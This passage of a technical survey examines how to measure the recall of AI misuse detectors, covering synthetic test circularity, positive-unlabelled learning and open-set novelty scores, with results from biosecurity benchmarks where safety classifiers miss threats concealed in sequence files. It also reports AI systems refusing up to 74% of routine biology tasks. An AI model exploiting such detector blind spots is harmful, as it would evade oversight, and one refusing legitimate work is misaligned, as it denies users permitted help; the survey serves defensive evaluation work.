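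Testers can reduce the overlap by deleting every training example that meets the held-out definition, whatever its original label. They can also hold out a whole family of harms, such as all weapons, and report recall separately for the requests least similar to the training data. But they can't remove what the underlying language model learned before it became a detector. Its earlier training data probably included a great deal about chemical weapons, so the test will still overstate recall for a harm that nobody has written about. If someone has defined the harm, the test may understate the recall a developer could achieve by adding synthetic examples.

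### A test with concealed biological threats

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses cases written by 14 experts. It has 46 "red-team" tasks, which conceal a biological hazard in a fictional research request, and 61 routine tasks adapted from published work. In one red-team task, the user wants help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin. In one routine task, the user wants molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom might.

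Wintermute and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The systems refused 7% to 74% of routine tasks and 1% to 62% of red-team tasks, and most refused routine tasks more often. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers conclude that refusals mostly depend on alarming words in the request, which are more common in the routine tasks.

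In August 2026, LatchBio, a company whose staff helped write the benchmark, tested six detectors in isolation on 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine ones (*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*). It ran each detector three times per task and took the majority verdict. The table gives two of the results, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Detector | Threats caught | 95% interval | Routine tasks refused | 95% interval |
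|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 of 33 (76%) | 59–87% | 22 of 40 (55%) | 40–69% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 of 33 (24%) | 13–41% | 11 of 40 (28%) | 16–43% |

LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy, but the model flagged threats no more often than routine work. Llama Guard 4, which used its own fixed categories, did better, flagging threats at a rate 21 points higher than routine work, but with so few tasks that gap could be due to chance. The categories it assigned were also wrong. Across the repeated runs, it applied its weapons category 34 times to routine tasks and only 3 times to threats. It labelled most of the threats it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or data files.

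Mistral's detector, Shieldstral, also received the policy. It scores each request, so LatchBio could measure its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen routine task. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Shieldstral's was 0.41, meaning that it usually scored the threat below the routine task. With 73 tasks, the approximate 95% interval is 0.28 to 0.54, so the result is consistent with a detector that can't tell the two groups apart. No threshold would make such a detector useful on these tasks.

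The format of the test probably lowered the scores. Wintermute and colleagues designed the tasks for agents that can open files and analyse sequences. The detectors had no such tools, so LatchBio pasted the files into the prompt. Long stretches of genetic code are an unusual input for these models, and one detector, WildGuard, sometimes replied with repetitive nonsense. The results are strong evidence that these detectors miss hazards hidden in data, but weaker evidence about how they handle requests that state the hazard in words.

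In its reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard treated one malicious gene-editing construct as ordinary crop improvement without checking the sequence, and passed it. Better policy wording wouldn't have helped, because the correct verdict required knowledge of what the sequence did. The model also flagged a gene drive against malaria. Its reasoning correctly identified the work as defensive, but the policy exempted defensive work only if it provided no "meaningful uplift" towards a weapon or a dangerous pathogen. A clearer exemption might have corrected this verdict.

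### When the same model writes the training and test examples

Synthetic evaluation becomes circular when one generator produces both the training and test examples. If the generator never produces examples of a particular approach to the harm, the detector doesn't learn to recognise that approach and isn't tested on it. A high score then shows that the detector has learned to recognise the kinds of examples the generator produces.

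Suppose the generator's requests resemble a share *c* of real harmful requests, and the detector catches a share *r* of that group. Its recall on the remaining real requests is unknown, so the true figure could lie anywhere in this range:

*c* × *r* ≤ true recall ≤ *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*)

If *c* is 60% and the synthetic test gives an *r* of 95%, true recall is between 57% and 97%. More synthetic examples from the same generator would make the estimate of *r* more precise but would not narrow this range. To estimate *c*, the developer would need a representative sample of real requests, which an unlabelled category lacks by definition.

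Sharma and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by testing with new attack techniques, but Anthropic's own models helped write both the training examples and the reference answers used for grading. The new attacks also weren't necessarily harder, since the classifier that reads answers did better on them than on familiar attacks. The researchers suspect that some of the new techniques garbled the model's answers and made them look more suspicious.

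A milder version of the problem may affect SafePyramid. Zhang and colleagues built it with models from four companies, including GPT-5.4, and the closely related GPT-5.5 scored highest. The models checked one another's work and experts reviewed it twice, which should catch wrong labels but may not reveal what all the generators left out.

Using a different company's model to write the test cases helps, though models trained on much the same public text may share blind spots. It is better to have the cases written by experts who haven't seen the training examples. These experts should be free to depart from the developer's list of subtopics, or the test will miss whatever the list leaves out.

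### From training text to production traffic

A detector can also do well on text from its training source and badly on real traffic. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, studied a self-harm detector trained on human writing from sources such as social media. It performed reasonably on similar text, but in production it had to judge machine-written text on any subject, and it raised so many false alarms that it was almost unusable. They suspected that the wider range of subjects and the change from human to machine writing were to blame.

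Synthetic training can create the opposite mismatch, where a detector trained on fluent machine-written requests has to classify hurried or misspelled human ones. A similar mismatch caused the nuclear detector's false alarms on Middle East news.

Developers can correct false positives more easily than misses. Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding wrongly flagged topics to the harmless constitution and retraining the classifier. Developers find many false positives in production traffic but hardly any misses. Each round of corrections could therefore lower recall on the unlabelled harm without the developer noticing, unless they also keep a separate set of harmful test cases.

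### What a definition can cover

The best argument for relying on a definition is that it can cover cases nobody has seen. A rule against helping anyone make a nerve agent covers new recipes, and a capable model may be able to apply it to them, whereas even a thousand known recipes can't show whether a classifier will recognise a new one. Liu and colleagues' test supports this argument to some extent. The three chat models in the table had no special training as detectors, but they caught 79–83% of violations of financial rules when the prompt contained the rules.

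A definition that refers to a list, as Anthropic's chemical constitution does, is easy to apply but leaves out any agent not yet on the list. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Anthropic notes that developers can quickly adapt a constitution to new attacks "as they're discovered", but this depends on someone discovering the attacks first.

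LatchBio's policy instead refers to "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. This covers agents that don't exist yet, but the detector has to judge what would help an attacker, and experts disagree on that kind of question. Developers can combine the two approaches by listing the known agents and adding a general rule for the rest. They should report recall separately for each part, because good results on the listed agents are weak evidence that the detector applies the general rule well.

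Even with a good definition, a developer can claim only that the detector catches a certain share of the test cases particular authors wrote from that definition, with a certain false positive rate on particular traffic. The claim covers dual-use requests only if the test includes legitimate requests for the same operational detail. It is much stronger when independent experts wrote the cases, but it still isn't an estimate of recall on real attackers.

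## What can positive-unlabelled learning train and measure?

Suppose a developer's investigators have confirmed 40 harmful cases, and nobody has read the millions of other requests. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning treats the 40 cases as positives and the traffic as a mixture that is mostly harmless but contains an unknown number of further positives.

The developer wants to use these data to train a detector and estimate its recall. Estimating recall is harder. A detector trained on a biased set of labelled cases can still rank requests sensibly, but the recall measured on those cases may be more than double the true figure.

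### From "labelled" to "harmful"

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a correction that much later work builds on. It uses three symbols:

- *x* is a request.
- *y* is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.
- *s* is 1 if someone has labelled the request as harmful and 0 if nobody has.

Every labelled request is harmful, but an unlabelled one could be either. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier to separate labelled requests from unlabelled ones. Its output, *g*(*x*), estimates P(*s* = 1 | *x*), the probability that a request like *x* has a label. The developer actually wants *f*(*x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability that the request is harmful. A request has a label only if it is harmful and someone labelled it, so:

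P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*) × P(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*)

Under SCAR, the last factor is the same for every harmful request. Call it *c*, the share of harmful requests that have a label. Dividing by it gives the correction:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) ÷ *c*

If investigators have labelled a tenth of all harmful requests, a request with a 4% chance of having a label has a 40% chance of being harmful.

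Because *c* is a constant, *f* and *g* rank requests in the same order, so a developer that flags the highest-scoring 0.05% of traffic doesn't need to know *c*. It can train on the labelled cases and treat all other traffic as harmless, and the ranking will still be right under SCAR.

To estimate *c*, Elkan and Noto average *g* over labelled cases held out of training. They reason that a certainly harmful request has *f* = 1, so its *g* equals *c*. In a simulation with 500 positives, a fifth of them labelled, they estimated *c* from 20 held-out cases as 0.193, close to the true 0.2. Prevalence is then the labelled share of all requests divided by *c*. If 10 requests in a million are labelled and *c* is 0.1, about 100 in a million are harmful.

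Dual-use requests bias this estimate because their text often doesn't make clear whether they are harmful. Suppose half of the harmful requests are unmistakable and the other half use wording that is harmful only 1% of the time. The average of *g* over the labelled cases is then about half of *c*, and the developer will conclude that harm is about twice as common as it is.

The labelled cases must also come from the same pool of traffic as the unlabelled ones. Cases from a police report or another company arrive separately, so their number depends on how many cases people happened to collect. Elkan and Noto note that prevalence can't be identified from such data, however many cases there are.

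Their test on real data was much easier than misuse detection. They looked for proteins that belonged in a specialised database but weren't yet in it, using 2,453 known members and 4,906 unlabelled records. About 7% of the unlabelled records were hidden positives, which is 700 times a rate of one in 10,000.

### Estimating the error rate when the prevalence is known

Another family of methods takes the prevalence as an input and uses it to work out how a detector performs on harmless requests, without having a sample of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, credit the central formula to du Plessis and colleagues. Training a detector means minimising its average penalty for wrong verdicts, which statisticians call its risk. The formula needs five symbols:

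- π is the prevalence.
- P⁺ is the average penalty on the labelled harmful cases when "harmful" counts as the right answer.
- P⁻ is the average penalty on the same cases when "harmless" counts as the right answer.
- U⁻ is the average penalty on unlabelled traffic when "harmless" counts as the right answer.
- N⁻ is the average penalty on truly harmless requests when "harmless" counts as the right answer. The developer can't measure it directly.

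The risk on all traffic combines the penalties on harmful and harmless requests:

risk = π × P⁺ + (1 − π) × N⁻

The traffic is itself a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, so U⁻ = π × P⁻ + (1 − π) × N⁻. Solving this for the N⁻ term and substituting gives the unbiased risk estimator:

risk = π × P⁺ + U⁻ − π × P⁻

With the simplest penalty, 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, P⁺ is the miss rate, P⁻ is the recall and U⁻ is the flag rate. The difference U⁻ − π × P⁻ is then the share of all requests that the detector wrongly flags. The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 80% that flags 500 requests in a million.

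| Assumed prevalence, per million | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 492 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 420 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | −300 |

The last row is impossible, so the prevalence can't exceed 625 per million if the recall is right. The other rows are all consistent with the data.

Assuming the wrong prevalence can reverse the choice between two detectors. Suppose the developer considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms, and 100 requests per million are truly harmful. A detector with 420 false alarms and 20 misses per million requests has a weighted error of 420 + 20 × 20 = 820, while flagging nothing has a weighted error of 100 × 20 = 2,000. If the developer assumes a prevalence of 10 per million, the estimates become 532 and 200, so training would favour a detector that never flags anything. If the developer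 instead assumes 500 per million, the estimated number of false alarms falls from 420 to 100, and training will allow far more flags than the developer intended.

Flexible models such as neural networks cause a further problem. They can memorise the labelled cases and score them as harmful with extreme confidence. Most penalties used in training grow with the model's confidence, so P⁻ becomes very large and the estimated risk drops below zero, even if the detector has learned nothing useful about new cases. Kiryo and colleagues (2017) prevent this by not letting the estimated penalty on harmless requests fall below zero:

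risk = π × P⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − π × P⁻)

When the difference turns negative, their training procedure also takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising. Hammoudeh and Lowd replace the maximum with an absolute value, which penalises negative estimates directly, and report similar or slightly better accuracy. Neither version corrects a prevalence that is set too low, because a low value makes the estimated penalty on harmless requests larger.

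Developers can also introduce an error by removing labelled cases from the traffic. If 100 requests per million are harmful and investigators label and remove half of them, the prevalence in the remaining pool falls to about 50 per million. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that methods designed for an untouched sample of traffic did significantly worse on such a pool unless the researchers adjusted for the change.

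In the same benchmark, no algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods did well. Wang and colleagues criticise many earlier papers for choosing settings on a validation set with labelled negatives, which PU learning is supposed to work without. They suggest choosing settings by the probability that a labelled positive scores higher than a random unlabelled example, which needs no estimate of prevalence. The objection to labelled negatives is weaker for misuse detectors, since almost any ordinary request is harmless. Among negatives, developers mainly lack verified examples of legitimate requests that look dangerous.

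Liu, Chang and colleagues pretrained a model on synthetic positive-unlabelled datasets so that it can classify a new dataset without further training (*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, 2026). The model beat four standard methods on average accuracy across 20 benchmarks, which the researchers adapted from general machine-learning collections.

### Reading recall and precision from the labelled cases

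Under SCAR, the labelled cases are a random sample of all harmful requests, so the share of held-out labelled cases that the detector flags estimates its recall. If it flags 32 of 40, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 65–90%.

Precision also depends on prevalence, as Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, set out:

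precision = prevalence × recall ÷ flag rate

A detector that has 80% recall and flags 0.05% of requests has a precision of 16% if one request in 10,000 is harmful, and 1.6% if one in 100,000 is. The labelled cases and the flag rate are the same in both scenarios, so they can't determine precision on their own.

The developer can measure precision by reviewing the flagged requests, then solve the formula for prevalence. In the earlier example, reviewers found 8 harmful requests among 500 flagged ones and couldn't tell whether the detector had missed 2 or 792. If 32 of 40 randomly selected harmful cases had triggered the detector, its estimated recall would be 80%, and the 1% recall implied by 792 misses would be implausible. The prevalence would then be about 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 per million. A truly random sample of even 40 harmful requests is therefore very useful, but investigators rarely have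 one.

Jain and colleagues also correct measures that developers calculate by treating all traffic as harmless. For AUC, the correction is:

true AUC = (measured AUC − prevalence ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − prevalence)

Treating all traffic as harmless changes a measured AUC of 0.95 by less than 0.0001 at a prevalence of one in 10,000, so a developer can ignore that error. The error matters more for the false positive rate at a strict threshold. In the table's second row, the measured rate is 500 per million when the true rate is 420.

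Jain and colleagues' method can also adjust for wrong labels. If 90% of the cases labelled harmful are truly harmful and the rest are a random sample of harmless requests, the detector will flag almost none of the mislabelled requests. A measured recall of 72% then means a true recall of about 80%. But if the detector flags the mislabelled requests as often as the truly harmful ones, the measured recall is already correct, and the same adjustment would wrongly raise it from 80% to 89%.

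Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, calculate a range for a classifier's performance instead of a single figure. They put an interval around the recall on the labelled positives, assume a number of hidden positives in the unlabelled data, and work out the fewest and the most of these that the classifier could have flagged. Suppose a million unlabelled requests contain 100 harmful ones, the classifier flags 500 requests, and the interval for recall is 65–90%. Between 65 and 90 of the flagged requests are then harmful, so precision is between 13% and 18%. If the number of hidden positives could be anywhere from 10 to 100, precision could be as low as 1.3%. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the prevalence, and more labelled cases won't reduce that part.

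A developer can still compare two detectors on the same traffic without knowing the prevalence. Multiplying precision by recall, and using the formula for precision, gives:

precision × recall = prevalence × (recall² ÷ flag rate)

The prevalence is the same for both detectors, so the one with the higher recall² ÷ flag rate also has the higher product of precision and recall. However, this criterion can favour a detector that misses most of the harm. A detector with 80% recall and a flag rate of 0.05% scores 1,280, while one with 40% recall and a flag rate of 0.01% scores 1,600. For a catastrophic harm, it makes more sense to set both detectors to the same flag rate and choose the one with higher recall.

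Most evidence that PU methods work comes from data where researchers knew all the labels and hid some of them. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviewed 51 papers and found that 42 used such engineered datasets. Knowing all the labels allows an exact evaluation, but if the researchers hide labels at random, the SCAR assumption holds by design. Nine of the 42 papers tried only one proportion of hidden positives.

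Of the 51 papers, 37 reported the F-measure, which combines precision and recall in one number, but only 7 reported recall and 5 reported precision. Five papers gave an F-measure for data with genuinely unknown labels without mentioning that the figure depended on the SCAR assumption. Saunders and Freitas argue that recall matters most when positives are rare and misses are costly, as in fraud detection. Three papers had genuine PU data and a task of that kind, and one of them reported recall.

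### When the labelled cases are the easy ones

Investigators tend to find the cases that earlier detectors flagged or that stood out for some other reason. Suppose all the labelled cases come from the blatant 30% of a category, such as requests that openly name a weapon. The detector catches 90% of blatant requests and 20% of the others. Its recall on the labelled cases is 90%, but its recall on the whole category is:

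0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Collecting 4,000 such cases instead of 40 would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

The estimate of prevalence is also wrong. Suppose investigators have labelled half of the blatant requests and none of the others, so that the true *c* is 15%. A classifier that can recognise blatant requests will learn that half of them have labels, and Elkan and Noto's method will estimate *c* as 50%. Dividing the labelled share of traffic by 50% instead of 15% gives 30% of the true prevalence, which is the prevalence of blatant requests alone. Both estimates omit the subtle requests, so they agree, and the developer cannot detect the error by comparing them.

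The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes weaker assumptions than SCAR. The most general is "selected at random", under which a harmful request's chance of being labelled, called its propensity score, can depend on its content. If developers know these scores, they can correct for the uneven labelling by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its score.

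Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests, of which 300 are blatant. Investigators label 50% of the blatant requests and 5% of the others, giving 150 blatant cases and 35 subtle ones. With the same detector as before, the unweighted recall is (135 + 7) ÷ 185, or 77%. Counting each blatant case twice and each subtle case 20 times restores the original proportions and gives the correct recall of 41%. But this result depends heavily on the 35 subtle cases, and on knowing that the subtle propensity is 5%. If that propensity were zero, there would be no labelled subtle cases to weight, so no correction would be possible.

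Bekker and Davis also describe a "probabilistic gap" assumption, under which positives that look more like negatives are less likely to have labels. This fits dual-use requests well, since reviewers are less likely to notice a weapons request that reads like vaccine research. Under this assumption, requests that are more likely to be harmful are also more likely to have labels, so a classifier trained on the labels still ranks requests in the right order. Training on the labelled cases can therefore produce a good detector, but measuring recall on them can greatly overstate how many harmful requests it catches.

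The ranking also fails if labels depend on something other than how harmful a request probably is. If the labelled cases came from an earlier detector that relied on keywords, for example, nearly all of them would contain those keywords. A new detector trained on these cases could learn the same keywords and do very well when tested on more cases from the same source. Red-team cases don't satisfy SCAR either, because red-teamers choose their own topics and wording.

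Estimating propensities from PU data requires further assumptions about how the labels arose. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticises the assumptions of existing methods and proposes a more general one. But a developer still has to justify that assumption for the investigators and detectors that produced its cases. Without that justification, it can claim recall only for the kinds of harmful request its labelling process could find. To include dual-use requests in the claim, it needs cases from a process that doesn't depend on how suspicious a request looks.

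### When the harm changes but harmless traffic does not

Attackers adapt, so even a random sample of last year's harmful requests may not represent this year's. Hammoudeh and Lowd allow the harmful class to change completely, as long as harmless requests stay the same. The developer needs labelled harmful cases and unlabelled traffic from the earlier period, unlabelled traffic from the current period, and the prevalence in both. One of their methods has three steps:

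1. Train a PU classifier on the old cases and old traffic, and use it to estimate the probability that each old request is harmless.
2. Weight each old request by that probability, so that the old traffic approximates a sample of harmless requests.
3. Train a new detector on this sample and the current traffic, using the risk estimator with the roles reversed. The developer now has a sample of the harmless class and infers the penalty on the harmful class by subtraction.

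The old harmful cases serve only to remove harm from the old traffic, so they don't have to resemble the new harm. In one test on images of handwritten digits, 0 and 2 were the negatives, 1 and 3 the old positives, and 5 and 7 the new positives. The standard non-negative estimator misclassified 30.9% of the images. Hammoudeh and Lowd's three methods misclassified 3.1–4.0%, and a classifier with labels for the new period misclassified 1.1%.

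They also trained on spam from 2005 and tested on spam from 2007. This broke their own assumption because the legitimate emails changed too, from mostly Enron messages to mostly messages from a university server. Their methods misclassified 25–33% of emails, compared with 35–41% for older methods and 0.6% for a classifier trained on labelled emails from 2007.

About half of the examples in these tests were positive. When harm is rare, much smaller changes in harmless traffic matter. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a new university course adds harmless biology questions that make up one request in 1,000. The old traffic has no such questions, so the third step treats them as new harm, and they outnumber the real harm ten to one. A new model release or a large new customer could easily change traffic by that much.

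### When there are no harmful labels at all

A developer without any harmful cases can collect a sample of verified harmless requests, use it as the labelled class, and treat the traffic as a mixture of harmless requests and an unknown harmful class. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) analysed this version of the problem.

Positive-unlabelled learning works better for training than for measurement. Requests that are more common in the traffic than in the harmless sample are more likely to be harmful, so a classifier trained to separate the two sets can rank requests correctly without knowing how common harmful requests are. Its score resembles a novelty score, except that the developer also uses the traffic to learn which departures from the harmless sample occur.

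The prevalence of harmful requests is harder to establish. Suppose every request is either type A or type B. Harmless requests are 90% type A and 10% type B, while harmful requests are split equally. If 2% of requests are harmful, 89.2% of all traffic is type A and 10.8% is type B. The developer knows the split in all traffic and the split among harmless requests, but not the split among harmful ones.

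Harmless requests can make up at most 89.2 ÷ 90, or 99.11%, of the traffic, because otherwise there would be more type A requests than the developer observed. At least 0.89% of requests must therefore be harmful. In general:

lowest possible prevalence = 1 − the smallest value, over all types, of (share of traffic ÷ share of harmless requests)

The data rule out values below 0.89% but none above it. The table shows three explanations that fit the data equally well, along with the recall of a detector that flags every type B request.

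| Prevalence | Harmful requests of type A | Harmful requests of type B | Recall of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% (the truth) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

A safety claim needs the worst-case recall. Recall is highest when prevalence is lowest, so a developer that reports recall at the lower bound on prevalence is giving the best case.

The bound equals the true prevalence only if some type of harmless request never occurs among the harmful ones. Even if such a type exists, harmful requests change its share of the traffic by far too little to measure. For example, nobody seeking a pathogen asks the model for a cake recipe, so harmful requests should reduce the share of recipes by a proportion equal to the prevalence. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the share falls by one part in 10,000, and demand for recipes varies by more than that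 from week to week.

Random sampling error is also a problem, even if the mix of harmless requests never changes. For a type that makes up 90% of requests, a comparison between two samples of a million each has a standard error of about 470 per million. To reduce this to 50 per million, the developer would need nearly 90 million verified harmless requests and as many from the traffic, and more for rarer types.

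Finally, the bound holds only if the verified sample represents all harmless requests. Reviewers may leave out legitimate but alarming work, such as research on vaccine escape, because they can't be sure it is harmless. That work then appears in the traffic but not in the sample, so the method counts it as harmful, and the estimated minimum prevalence can exceed the true prevalence.

### The nearest applied evidence

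No published study seems to have trained a misuse detector by PU learning on real traffic and checked its recall on dual-use requests. The closest work tests related methods on benchmarks.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies PU learning to monitors that watch AI agents for unsafe behaviour. Between 39% and 58% of the monitors' alarms were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. The researchers wanted human reviewers to see the likely false alarms first and clear them, so they treated "safe" as the positive class. In each setting, 40 verified safe runs were the labelled cases and the alarms were the unlabelled mixture.

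The SCAR assumption fails here by construction, because the labelled runs are safe ones that the monitor accepted, while the researchers were looking for safe ones that it had wrongly rejected. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by shifting the representations of the labelled runs towards the boundary between accepted and rejected runs. They also give plausible false alarms less weight as unsafe examples in training, and combine the rankings of several models.

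The four settings had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. A reviewer who read 27 of them in random order would expect to find 12.7 false alarms. Ranking the alarms with the standard non-negative estimator was no better than chance, with an average of 12.7 false alarms in the first 27. The best existing method averaged 17.0 and the new one 22.7. On a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, the new method placed 94 false alarms in the first 5%, compared with 66 for the same existing method.

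This is useful evidence that a biased set of labels can make standard PU methods fail and that modelling the bias can recover some of the lost performance. The rankings were still weak, with an average AUC of 0.62 for the new method. The study also can't show how much harm the monitors missed, because it ranks only runs that had already triggered an alarm.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, come closer to misuse detection. They study malicious prompts that combine images and text, training on an unlabelled mixture of benign and malicious prompts. Their method finds the directions in which the model's internal representations vary most, provisionally labels prompts that lie far out along them as malicious, and trains a classifier on those labels. With 0.5% of the mixture malicious, average AUC across three pairs of datasets was 0.93 for one model and 0.95 for another. OpenAI's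 GPT-5.4, asked to judge the same prompts, reached 0.89.

The AUC was still 0.88 on one pair of datasets when the mixture contained a single malicious prompt. However, the researchers chose the method's settings by checking how well it separated malicious prompts from benign ones in a set of 100 labelled prompts. This labelled set probably contained more malicious prompts than the mixture with only one. The method therefore reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it, and a developer working on a category without labelled examples would have no labelled malicious prompts for choosing the settings.

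The mixtures also came from public benchmarks instead of real traffic. In one pair, the malicious prompts came from a jailbreak collection and the benign ones from a set of image captions, so a detector could score well partly by telling the two collections apart. The researchers report additional checks for this problem. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.95 may catch few attacks at the strict thresholds developers use in production, because AUC averages performance over all thresholds.

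In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) show what unlabelled prompts can add, although their study isn't PU learning because they had labels for both classes. They trained a small classifier on 200 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, and used the rest of a 77,000-prompt dataset without its labels. The best method raised the F-measure for harmful prompts from 0.75 to 0.80. With 2,000 labelled prompts it reached 0.86, compared with 0.87 for a classifier trained on every label.

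The gains didn't always carry over to other data. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the classifier trained on 2,000 labels alone scored 0.66, and the methods that added unlabelled prompts all scored between 0.58 and 0.63. Dinută and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled prompts, which all came from the same dataset as the labelled ones, were not varied enough. The labelled prompts were also drawn at random from each class, but a developer's confirmed misuse cases are almost never a random sample.

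## Can a detector recognise a harm category it was never shown?

Positive-unlabelled learning can detect an unfamiliar harm only if the harm already occurs in the training traffic. Open-set detection is designed to flag an unfamiliar harm when it first arrives, by identifying requests that belong to none of the classes in the training data.

An ordinary "closed-set" classifier assigns every input one of the labels it was trained on. A detector trained on insults, fraud and malware will label a request about a new pathogen either as harmless or as one of those three categories. An open-set detector can also label the request "unknown", and the developer can then send it to a reviewer.

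### Labels in empty space

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, using image recognition. In their example, a classifier has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. A raccoon falls on the dogs' side, so the classifier labels it a dog. It would label anything else on that side a dog too, no matter how little the object resembled the dogs in the training data.

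They call the space far from all training examples "open space" and define a measure of how much of it a classifier claims for a label:

open-space risk = open space that gets the label ÷ all space that gets the label

For a misuse detector, the important label is "harmless", because a new harm that gets this label goes through. Suppose every request has a position on a line that starts at −89. The harmless training requests lie between 0 and 10, and the known harms between 12 and 15. A classifier with one boundary at 11 labels everything from −89 to 11 harmless. The open-space risk is the share of that stretch that contains no training examples, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Adding a second boundary at −1 shortens the stretch to 12, of which 2 contains no training examples, so the risk falls to about 17%. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second boundary in much this way.

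A developer could reduce the risk further by accepting only near-copies of the training requests, but the detector would then flag harmless requests that are worded differently. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise open-space risk plus a weighted error on the training data. The developer has to choose the weight without any data on the unknown classes.

They also propose a measure of how open a problem is:

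openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes)]

If a detector must identify the 10 harms it learned but meets 20 in use, the task has an openness of 18%. Openness can't be calculated for undiscovered harms because nobody knows how many classes the detector will meet.

### Three kinds of novelty score

The easiest novelty score to compute is the classifier's own confidence. A developer treats a request as novel if no label gets a high probability. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of the field, argues that "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier can have low confidence on a borderline request of a familiar kind and high confidence on a request unlike anything in its training data.

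Part of the problem is that converting a classifier's raw scores to probabilities discards their overall size. Scores of 4 for "harmless" and 0 for "harmful" give 98% confidence in "harmless", and so do scores of 14 and 10. The energy score, −log(e^a + e^b) for raw scores *a* and *b*, keeps this information. It is about −4 in the first example and −14 in the second, and a lower value suggests a more familiar input. Bendale and Boult (2016) instead add a layer to a neural network that estimates the probability of an unknown class, and they prove that it limits open-space risk.

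Distance scores compare a request with the training examples directly. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), placing texts with similar meanings close together. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from a new request to its *k* closest training examples. Developers often use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

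This example uses two dimensions, though real embeddings can have a thousand. Suppose the training data contain three recipes, at angles of 0°, 10° and 20°, and three questions about vaccine research, at 60°, 70° and 80°. With *k* = 2, the recipe at 0° has neighbours at distances of 0.015 and 0.060, so its score is 0.038. This is the highest score when each of the six training examples is compared with the other five, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.038.

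| New request | Angle | Two nearest examples | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request worded as vaccine research | 65° | 60° and 70° | 0.004 | Familiar |
| Harmless question about medieval law | 120° | 80° and 70° | 0.296 | Novel |
| Weapons request written in code | 140° | 80° and 70° | 0.579 | Novel |

The question about medieval law looks more suspicious than the disguised weapons request because the training data contain vaccine research but no law.

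A related score, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a request lies from the average of a class and adjusts for how much the class varies in each direction. A small departure counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used Mahalanobis distance and ordinary straight-line distance, which lacks this adjustment, to separate 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for straight-line distance.

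A density-based detector estimates how likely the training distribution is to produce a given input and flags unlikely inputs. This can fail because the most likely input may not resemble a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has about 600 heads. The detector can therefore rate a very odd input as likely. Ganguly and colleagues try to avoid this by testing whether an input is typical of the safe data.

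Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither a classifier's confidence nor distance in its feature space measures novelty. They find that the resulting errors persist with larger models and more data, and that density models have their own fundamental limitations.

### What no novelty score can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general. They call it learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on known classes, gets ever closer to the best achievable error rate as its training data grow, for every combination of known and unknown classes under consideration.

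One obstacle is overlap between known and unknown classes. Suppose a certain wording appears in 1% of harmless requests and in every request about an undiscovered harm. The detector has to either flag or allow requests with that wording, and the better choice depends on how common the harm is.

| Share of traffic that is the new harm | Error rate if the detector flags the wording | Error rate if the detector allows it |
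|---|---|---|
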